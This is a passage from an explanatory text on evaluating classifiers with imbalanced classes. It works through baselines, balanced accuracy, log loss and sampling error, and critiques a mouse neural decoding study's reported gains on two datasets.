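Another way to get new examples is to generate them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, added artificial portraits to the training data of two programs that recognise ten genetic syndromes from a patient's face. Their test set was uneven, with 135 of 558 images from one syndrome. For one program, accuracy was highest (90.2%) with half of the artificial images, but balanced accuracy was highest (89.1%) with a quarter of them. These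 differences were no larger than the variation between training runs, so the results don't show which amount is best for either measure. The researchers also picked the best version of each model on the same images that they used to report its accuracy, which inflates all the results.

### When the weights stop working

A large neural network can fit all its training examples, including the rare ones. The penalty for each example is then close to zero, so multiplying it by a class weight of 3.33 makes almost no difference. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found that weights affected deep networks early in training, but that the effect faded with further training if the network could separate the classes in its training data. Batch normalisation and L2 regularisation restored part of the effect.

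In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with ten, and tracked its learning step by step. Without loss weighting, the network distinguished the two common digits from each other by step 40 and common digits from rare ones by step 150, but did not distinguish the two rare digits from each other until step 183. With weighting, it was making similar progress on all four by step 70. The researchers also proved, in a simplified mathematical model of the same situation, that weighting evens out the speed of learning but does not change the end point.

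Other experiments broadly agree. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), weighting helped simple models on uneven data but made no visible difference to deep networks on photographs, and in this case L2 regularisation did not restore the effect. Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, trained networks on 30 uneven two-class datasets. The networks eventually fitted the rare class almost perfectly in training but recognised it much less well in new data. Oversampling raised recall for the rare class, usually while lowering it for the common class. The Maine classifiers were less likely to overfit in this way. Logistic regression had 65 adjustable parameters for 60,000 pixels, far too few to fit every pixel exactly.

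Logit adjustment after training avoids the problem because it acts on the answers directly. But dividing by the class shares in the training data is correct only if the model's probabilities are accurate, as *Prior2Posterior* (2024) points out, and large networks are often overconfident. Menon and colleagues therefore treat τ as a setting to tune. On a ten-class long-tailed set, adjustment lowered the balanced error from 27.2% to 22.6% with τ = 1, and to 19.1% with the best τ. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also object in *Beyond Logit Adjustment* that the adjustment shifts a class's score by the same amount for every input, while a model may underrate a rare class badly in some images and hardly at all in others.

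### Scoring probabilities instead of decisions

Balancing also distorts the predicted probabilities. In the three-class example, a model trained with equal class weights assigns class 3 a probability of 60% when the signal is 3, but the true probability is 25%. Averaged over all inputs, the model gives class 3 a probability of 29.6%, about three times its share of the inputs.

The distortion is easy to undo if the model has learned the balanced probabilities accurately. Multiplying 20%, 20% and 60% by the class shares gives 0.14, 0.04 and 0.06, and dividing each by their sum recovers the original 58%, 17% and 25%. But someone who treats the 60% as the actual probability will greatly overestimate it, and the error won't show up in accuracy or balanced accuracy.

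Log loss does. It is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the true class. No predictor that ignores the input can expect a lower log loss than one that always reports the class shares, whose score is the entropy of those shares:

−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.80 nats

(A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) This is the counterpart of the majority baseline, and the signal does beat it:

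| Predicted probabilities | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Log loss | Multi-class AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The class shares, whatever the signal | 70% | 33.3% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The correct probabilities given the signal | 70% | 33.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The probabilities from class-balanced training | 60% | 60% | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Only the last two columns show that the second predictor uses the signal and the first does not. The third row has the best balanced accuracy but a worse log loss than predicting the class shares alone.

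Log loss heavily penalizes overconfidence. A model that follows the signal and assigns 99% probability to its answer each time has a log loss of about 2.1, even though its answers are informative. The entropy baseline can also mislead when the class shares change between training and testing. In the 2017 tweet contest, always predicting the training shares gives a log loss of 1.17 on the test tweets, which is worse than the 1.10 from giving each of the three classes a probability of one third.

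If the costs of the errors are known, normalised expected cost is more direct, since any value below 1 means the classifier beats the best constant answer. Suppose that missing class 3 costs five times as much as any other error. Always answering "class 1" then costs 70 units per 100 examples, and following the signal costs 56, a score of 0.80. The best rule answers "class 3" to a signal of 3 and "class 1" to everything else, which costs 54 and scores 0.77.

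Like balanced accuracy, class-balanced training weights errors differently by class, in this example treating a missed class-3 case as seven times as bad as a missed class-1 case. For two classes, *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for class shares and error penalties separately, multiplying the ratio of the shares by the ratio of the penalties to set the decision threshold. In the Maine training data, other land was 3.4 times as common as cultivated land, so the ideal balanced classifier is the right one when missing a cultivated pixel is 3.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

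AUC requires neither misclassification costs nor a threshold, since it measures only how well a model ranks examples. One multi-class version compares random examples from two classes and measures how often the example from the first class has the higher predicted probability of that class, with ties counting half. It then averages the results over all ordered pairs of classes.

With two classes, dividing by the class shares never changes the order of the examples, so logit adjustment doesn't change AUC. Comparing the AUC of the two Maine random forests would therefore help show whether the balanced sample improved the ranking of the pixels or only moved the threshold.

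But AUC doesn't measure whether the probabilities are right, as the last row of the table shows, or how many alarms will be false. For a test with only yes-or-no results, AUC equals balanced accuracy, which doesn't account for precision.

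## Reading a mouse's visual stimulus from its neurons, with sixteen classes and three corrections

*Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain* (Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues, 2019) reports recordings from about 30,000 neurons in ten mice over 39 sessions. On each trial, the screens to the left and right of the mouse each showed either nothing or a striped patch of low, medium or high contrast, which makes 4 × 4 = 16 contrast pairs. The mouse earned water by turning a wheel to indicate the side with the higher contrast, or by keeping the wheel still if both screens were empty.

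In May 2026 a group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, used these recordings to test a brain decoder, a classifier that predicts what an animal saw or did from the activity of its neurons. *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale* covers three targets: the contrast pair (16 classes), the side of the stimulus (three classes) and the mouse's response (three classes).

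The decoder first uses Mamba, a neural network that processes sequences step by step, to forecast each neuron's firing rate in the next 50 milliseconds from its spike counts over the last half second. Mamba is trained only on spikes, not on the pictures or the mouse's behaviour. A logistic regression fitted separately to each session, called the readout, then predicts a class from the forecast rates in each 50-millisecond bin. The decoder's answer for a trial is the class predicted most often across its bins. The researchers fitted the readouts on 80% of the trials and tested them on the remaining 1,994.

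Spike forecasting also has a majority-class problem, because a neuron's spike count is zero in most bins. *SpikeProphecy* (Minnick, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark, compared Mamba with a rule that repeats each neuron's previous count. The rule's forecasts had practically no correlation with the actual counts (−0.003, against 0.500 for Mamba). Its mean absolute error was still lower, at 0.260 against 0.283, because it usually forecasts zero and the actual count is usually zero.

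### Six times chance, or 1.4 times

The Santa Cruz group wanted to know whether forecast rates reveal more about behaviour than the spike counts themselves. They therefore fitted similar linear readouts to the counts. The closest comparison sums each neuron's counts over the same half second that Mamba sees. These are the results for the contrast pair:

| Input to the readout | Accuracy per bin | Accuracy per trial | Lift per trial |
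|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in one 50 ms bin | 26.2% | 34.7% | 8.6 points |
| Counts summed over 500 ms | 28.6% | 35.5% | 9.4 points |
| Counts in ten separate bins | 28.3% | 35.1% | 9.0 points |
| Forecast rates, average of three training runs | 27.9% | 37.6% | 11.5 points |

The accuracy of 37.6% is six times uniform chance, which is 1/16, or 6.25%. Both screens were empty on 26.1% of the test trials, so always answering "blank" would be right 26.1% of the time. The accuracy is only 1.4 times this majority baseline, and the gain over it is 16% of the largest possible gain.

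The Santa Cruz group point out this problem and leave the contrast result out of their abstract and conclusion. But their description of a possible brain–computer interface still lists a two-to-three-point gain in contrast accuracy among the benefits of using forecasts.

The per-bin accuracies are harder to judge, because long trials contribute more bins than short ones. On a blank trial the mouse must stay still for 1.5 seconds after a tone, while a quick turn ends a stimulus trial sooner. If the bins cover the whole trial, blank trials probably supply more than 26.1% of them, and accuracies of 26% to 29% may be no better than always answering "blank". The forecast rates are also slightly less accurate per bin than the summed counts, and are more accurate only when the bins' predictions are combined by vote.

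Having many classes biases the most accurate readout more strongly toward the most common one. The other 15 contrast pairs average 4.9% of trials each, so blank trials are 5.3 times as common as an average pair. The most accurate readout outputs such a pair instead of "blank" only if the neural activity is more than 5.3 times as likely under that pair as under a blank trial.

This can also distort the answer to a coarser question, such as which side had the stronger stimulus. Suppose a readout gives "blank" a probability of 25%, each of the six pairs with a stronger left stimulus 9%, and each of the six with a stronger right stimulus 3.5%. The most probable pair is "blank", although the probabilities for a stronger left stimulus add up to 54%. The researchers met a related problem when they first measured stimulus side. They converted the forecast readout's 16-class answers into sides, but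 used a separate three-class classifier for the count readouts. The forecasts showed a gain on side only once both inputs had a direct three-class readout.

### Where the 2.9 points came from

To remove the influence of the blank trials, the researchers retrained the readouts with class weights, which count each blank trial about a quarter as much as before. They also scored every readout by balanced accuracy and by non-majority accuracy, the accuracy on trials outside the commonest class. The diagnosis uses one of the three training runs and the counts summed over 500 milliseconds:

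| Training | Input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Non-majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forecast rates | 38.3% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary | Spike counts | 35.4% | 16.9% | 18.9% |
| | Gain from forecasts | +2.9 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| Class-balanced | Forecast rates | 35.3% | 19.4% | 22.4% |
| Class-balanced | Spike counts | 35.5% | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| | Gain from forecasts | −0.2 | +1.9 | +2.6 |
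| None | Always "blank" | 26.1% | 1.6% (as printed) | 0.0% |

(The last gain is 2.6 and not 2.7 because of rounding.)

Accuracy is the average of the recall on blank trials and the non-majority accuracy, weighted by 26.1% and 73.9%. The table therefore determines the recall on blank trials, which the researchers don't report. For the forecast readout with ordinary training it is

(0.383 − 0.739 × 0.207) / 0.261 = 0.88

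The same calculation for the other readouts, converted into approximate numbers of trials, gives:

| Training | Input | Blank trials right, of 520 | Stimulus trials right, of 1,474 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Forecast rates | 459 (88%) | 305 |
| Ordinary | Spike counts | 427 (82%) | 279 |
| Class-balanced | Forecast rates | 374 (72%) | 330 |
| Class-balanced | Spike counts | 418 (80%) | 290 |

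With ordinary training, the forecasts gain 32 correct answers on blank trials and 26 on stimulus trials, which account for 1.6 and 1.3 of the 2.9 points respectively. The researchers write that most of the gain comes from recognising blank trials, which is true by a small margin.

After class-balanced training, the forecast readout gets 40 more stimulus trials right than the count readout but 44 fewer blank ones, so its gain in accuracy disappears. With class weights, the forecast readout lost 85 correct answers on blank trials and gained 25 on stimulus trials, while the count readout lost nine and gained 11. The count readout may have changed less because, with around 700 neurons and a median of about 160 training trials per session, it could fit its training examples almost perfectly, which leaves class weights with little effect.

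The −0.2 is weak evidence against the forecasts, because class-balanced training is designed to give up some plain accuracy for better balanced accuracy. When the measure matches the training, the gain is 2.9 points of accuracy after ordinary training and 1.9 points of balanced accuracy after balanced training. The forecast readout with ordinary training also got more trials of both kinds right than either version of the count readout.

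Balanced accuracy still contains the recall on blank trials, but with a weight of only 1/16. Removing it leaves the average recall over the 15 other pairs:

| Training | Forecast rates | Spike counts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.1% | 12.6% | +1.5 |
| Class-balanced | 15.9% | 13.3% | +2.6 |

These averages are well below the non-majority accuracies of 19% to 22%, so the readouts classify the more common of the 15 pairs more accurately than the rare ones.

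### A misprinted baseline

The printed balanced accuracy of 1.6% for always answering "blank" is wrong. The correct value is 1/16, or 6.25%, as for any blind guess. The researchers probably divided the 26.1% accuracy by the 16 classes, which gives 1.6%, instead of averaging the recalls.

The mistake seems confined to that row, because dividing 38.3% by 16 would give 2.4%, not 18.7%. But it makes the readouts look much better than they are, since a balanced accuracy of 18.7% is nearly 12 times the printed baseline and only three times the correct one. Rescaled balanced accuracy is 0.13 for the forecast readout and 0.11 for the count readout with ordinary training, and 0.14 and 0.12 with balanced training.

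### What non-majority accuracy leaves out

Non-majority accuracy is appealing because always naming the commonest class scores 0. But 0 is the lowest possible score, and other blind guesses do better. In the three-class example, the examples outside class 1 are 20 from class 2 and 10 from class 3:

| Rule | Non-majority accuracy | Accuracy on all examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always name class 1 | 0% | 70% |
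| Always name class 2 | 66.7% | 20% |
| Follow the signal | 60% | 60% |
| Name class 3 if the signal is 3, otherwise class 2 | 73.3% | 22% |

Always guessing class 2 scores higher than following the signal, even though it uses no information. Leaving out the largest class makes one of the remaining classes the new majority, so non-majority accuracy needs a new majority baseline.

The researchers give no such baseline for the mouse data. It must be at least 1/15, or 6.7%, and is probably higher, because Steinmetz and colleagues showed easy pairs more often to keep the mice motivated. The six easy pairs, out of 15, were high contrast against nothing, high against low, and medium against nothing, each in both directions. If each of these were three times as common as each of the other nine, always guessing the same easy pair would be correct on 11.1% of the stimulus trials, about half the readouts'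 accuracy.

Non-majority accuracy also doesn't count false alarms. In the three-class example, the rule that scores best on this measure never predicts class 1, so it gets all 70 class 1 examples wrong without lowering its score. Class-balanced training also makes a readout predict the majority class less often. After balancing, the forecast readout predicted a stimulus on about 146 of the 520 blank trials, compared with 61 before. None of these extra errors affects its non-majority accuracy, which rose from 20.7% to 22.4%.

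Recall on blank trials has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't count the stimulus trials that a readout mislabels as blank. The published figures don't include the rates of these false alarms. If they were 60% for the forecast readout and 54% for the count readout, informedness on the question "blank or not?" would be the same for both (0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28 and 0.82 − 0.54 = 0.28). The forecast readout's higher recall would then reflect only a greater tendency to predict "blank".

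Two tests would avoid both problems. One would use informedness to score the distinction between blank and stimulus trials. The other would use only stimulus trials, remove "blank" from the possible answers, and compute balanced accuracy over the 15 remaining pairs. In the three-class example, removing class 1 leaves a choice between classes 2 and 3. Following the signal, and tossing a coin when it reads 1, gets 70% of each class right, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

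A readout could recognise many blank trials from the absence of movement, so even a perfect score on "blank or not?" might not come from vision. The mouse is supposed to keep still on a blank trial. In nearly every region they recorded, Steinmetz and colleagues found neurons that respond when the mouse starts to move, while neurons that respond to visual stimuli were confined to fewer areas.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the score the mouse's response could account for. Suppose a guesser knows only what the mouse did, and answers "blank" if it kept still, or "high contrast against nothing" on the appropriate side if it turned the wheel. Steinmetz and colleagues report that with a single high-contrast stimulus, the mice turned the wheel the wrong way on 1.7% of trials and didn't turn it at all on 10.1%. If the left and right versions of that stimulus each make up 8% of all trials,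 and the mice keep still on 80% of blank trials, the guesser is right about 35% of the time, roughly as often as the count readouts. The mouse's response can't be read from the counts with certainty, so it can't explain the readouts' whole score. But a claim to decode contrast would need a comparison with such a guesser.

### Sampling error with many small classes

The gains that remain after the corrections are about two points, so they could partly be luck. The researchers publish no confidence intervals for the diagnosis.

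A non-majority accuracy of 22.4% on 1,474 trials has a standard error of

√(0.224 × 0.776 / 1,474) = 0.011

or 1.1 points. For the count readout it is 1.0 point. If the two readouts' errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and a 95% interval around the gain of 2.6 would run from about −0.3 to 5.5.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, since both readouts used the same neurons on the same trials. Trials that both readouts get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the more the readouts agree, the smaller its standard error. For the 2.6-point gain to be significant at the 5% level, the other readout would also have to be right on at least 100 to 120 of the roughly 290 stimulus trials that the count readout got right. If the errors were independent, this overlap would be about 65. The required overlap is plausible,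 because some stimuli are much easier to recognise than others. The 1.8-point gain after ordinary training would need an overlap of about 200 out of 279, which is more doubtful.

Balanced accuracy has a different standard error, because each class contributes its own uncertainty:

standard error = (1/K) × √[Σ rₖ(1 − rₖ) / nₖ]

where rₖ is the recall of class k and nₖ is the number of test examples in it. Small classes contribute most, since nₖ is in the denominator. For the signal in the three-class example, with 100 test examples, the standard error is 4.9 points for accuracy, 6.6 for balanced accuracy and 8.9 for non-majority accuracy, which rests on only 30 examples.

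If the 15 stimulus pairs were equally common, each would have about 98 test trials, and the balanced accuracy of each readout would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. The error could be somewhat larger if some pairs were more common than others. In a class with 20 test trials, one correct answer adds 0.31 points to balanced accuracy but only 0.05 points to accuracy, so six lucky answers in that class would produce the whole gain of 1.9 points.

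Small classes also make training harder. With a median of about 160 training trials per session, a readout is trained on roughly eight examples of the average stimulus pair. The researchers found that accuracy on the three-class targets levelled off after about 120 to 140 training trials, while accuracy on contrast took 160 or more.

These calculations treat every trial as independent, but all the trials in a session share one readout and one set of neurons. The 40 extra stimulus trials that the forecasts got right after balancing amount to about one per session. Resampling whole sessions, or whole mice, would test whether that advantage is widespread or comes from a few good recordings.

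Training runs add another source of variation. Each run starts from different random numbers, fixed by a seed, and the researchers used seed 42 for the diagnosis. It gave the best contrast accuracy of the three:

| Network | Contrast accuracy in each run | Average gain over summed counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 38.3%, 37.4%, 37.2% | 2.1 points |
| Transformer | 37.8%, 38.0%, 37.7% | 2.3 points |
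| LRU | 36.2%, 36.3%, 36.4% | 0.8 points |
| NDT2-style | 36.3% | 0.8 points |

The researchers probably didn't choose seed 42 for its contrast score, since it was the default throughout the project and gave the lowest of the three accuracies for the mouse's response. But the gain they set out to diagnose was 2.9 points, which is larger than the three-run average of 2.1. They didn't repeat the class-balanced analysis with the other seeds or networks.

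All ten runs beat the 35.5% accuracy from the summed counts, so a lucky training run is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A lucky choice of test trials still could, because every run used the same ones. The published figure of 37.6 ± 0.3% therefore understates the uncertainty. The 0.3 covers only the variation between runs, while the choice of test trials alone gives a standard error of 1.1 points.

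### Chance for the three-class targets

The abstract of *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale* leads with the three-class results. Across the three runs, the forecast readout identified the mouse's response on 75.7% of trials and the side of the stimulus on 66.1%. The researchers take chance as 33.3%, describe these results as 2.3 times chance and about twice chance, and state that class imbalance doesn't affect them. They don't support this with the share of trials in each class, but the task's design allows a rough check.

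If the three classes for stimulus side are left, right and blank, then 26.1% of trials are blank and the other 73.9% are left or right, so the larger of those two classes has at least 37% of trials. The researchers don't explain how they classify trials with equal contrasts on both sides. If they count those trials as blank, the three classes could be almost equal. The majority baseline is therefore probably between 33% and 37%, provided that the experiment treated left and right alike, and 66.1% is 1.8 to 2 times as high.

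The class shares for the response depend on how often the mice kept still. They failed to turn on 10% of trials with a single high-contrast stimulus and 30% of trials with a single low-contrast one. If they failed to turn on 15% of all stimulus trials and kept still on every blank trial, 37% of responses would be "no turn". If they kept still on only two thirds of the blank trials, "no turn" would fall to 28% and each direction of turn would have about 36%. In both cases the majority baseline is at most about 37%, so the accuracy of 75.7% is about twice the baseline, not 2.3 times. A strong preference for one side in some mice would raise the baseline for their sessions.

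Uniform chance is therefore a fair approximation for both targets in this dataset. Since the classes are nearly equal in size, accuracy and balanced accuracy should also be close, and favouring one class can add little to accuracy. The choice of count readout for comparison matters more for the response result. The researchers report a gain of four to six points over the two readouts that use the same half second of activity. But the readout that uses a single 50-millisecond bin scored 72.1%, higher than either of those, and the gain over it is about 3.5 points.

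### Sixty per cent on the second dataset

The Santa Cruz group repeated the test on 66 sessions from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between many research groups. Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, describe how ten laboratories made these recordings, all aiming for the same place in the brain. There were 7,651 test trials:

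| Target | Spike counts | Forecast rates | Chance, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 85.2% | 85.1% | 50% |
| Contrast | 59.9% | 59.8% | 6.25% |
| Side | 67.1% | 69.2% | 50% |

The task was different this time. Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues (2021) explain in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* that the stimulus appears on only one side and the mouse has to turn the wheel to bring it to the centre of the screen, so keeping still never earns a reward. The Santa Cruz group therefore adjusted chance to 50% for response and side, but left it at 6.25% for contrast. Both readouts appear to recognise contrast far better than before, at almost ten times this unadjusted chance level.

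This task has nine classes, not sixteen. *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task* (2026), which uses the same task, counts nine conditions: four contrasts on each side, plus trials without a stimulus. Uniform chance is therefore 11.1%.

The nine conditions aren't equally common either. According to *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), the experimenters' program chooses among contrasts of 100%, 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and 0% with equal probability. About 20% of trials therefore have no stimulus, and each of the other eight conditions makes up about 10%, so the majority baseline is about 20%. Both readouts would be about three times as accurate as this baseline.

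However, it is hard to believe that they are. With nine conditions, a correct answer on a stimulus trial must also have the correct side. The readouts for side were right on only 67% to 69% of trials, so a contrast accuracy of 60% would mean that a readout with the right side almost always had the right contrast too. In the first dataset, accuracy was 66% for side and 38% for contrast. The weakest stimuli were also hard for the animals themselves. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues measured an average contrast threshold of 14.3% in trained mice, which is above the contrasts of 6.25% and 12.5%.

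A simpler explanation is that the conversion to 16 classes merged some of the conditions. The paper doesn't explain how it fits nine conditions into a scheme designed for two simultaneous stimuli with four contrast levels each. If the conversion treated 6.25% as no stimulus, the commonest class would have a share of about 40%. If it did the same with 12.5%, the share would be 60%:

| Contrasts counted as "no stimulus" | Majority baseline | Approximate lift of both readouts |
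|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40 points |
| 0% and 6.25% | 40% | 20 points |
| 0%, 6.25% and 12.5% | 60% | 0 points |

In the last case, always answering with the most common class might score as well as either readout. Publishing that class's share would settle this conjecture.

The researchers suggest that the forecasts and summed counts tied because the longer trials and simpler choice in this task let the counts capture most of the information about contrast that the forecasts carry. If the majority baseline is 60%, another explanation is that both readouts mostly predicted the most common class, so the test revealed little about either. Balanced accuracy would distinguish the two explanations, but the class-balanced diagnosis covers only the first dataset.

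Side has a different problem in this task. After 90 trials in which left and right are equally likely, the sessions alternate between blocks of 20 to 100 trials in which one side has a probability of 80%. Over a whole session the two sides balance out, so the pooled majority baseline is about 50%. But someone who knew the current block and always named its more likely side would be right on half of the first 90 trials and 80% of the rest. Banga and colleagues required at least 400 trials per session, and at that length such a guesser would score

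(0.5 × 90 + 0.8 × 310) / 400 = 73%

and more in longer sessions. (Trials without a stimulus also have an assigned side, with the same probabilities.) This is higher than either readout's score for side.

The readouts may share some of this guesser's advantage. The researchers held out individual trials, so most test trials came from blocks that also supplied training trials. Mice learn which side is currently more likely and use that knowledge when the stimulus is faint, so their neural activity may well reflect the block. Holding out whole blocks would stop a readout from recognising individual blocks by slow changes in the recording. Comparing left and right trials within the same type of block would be a stricter test, because the more likely side would be the same for all of them.
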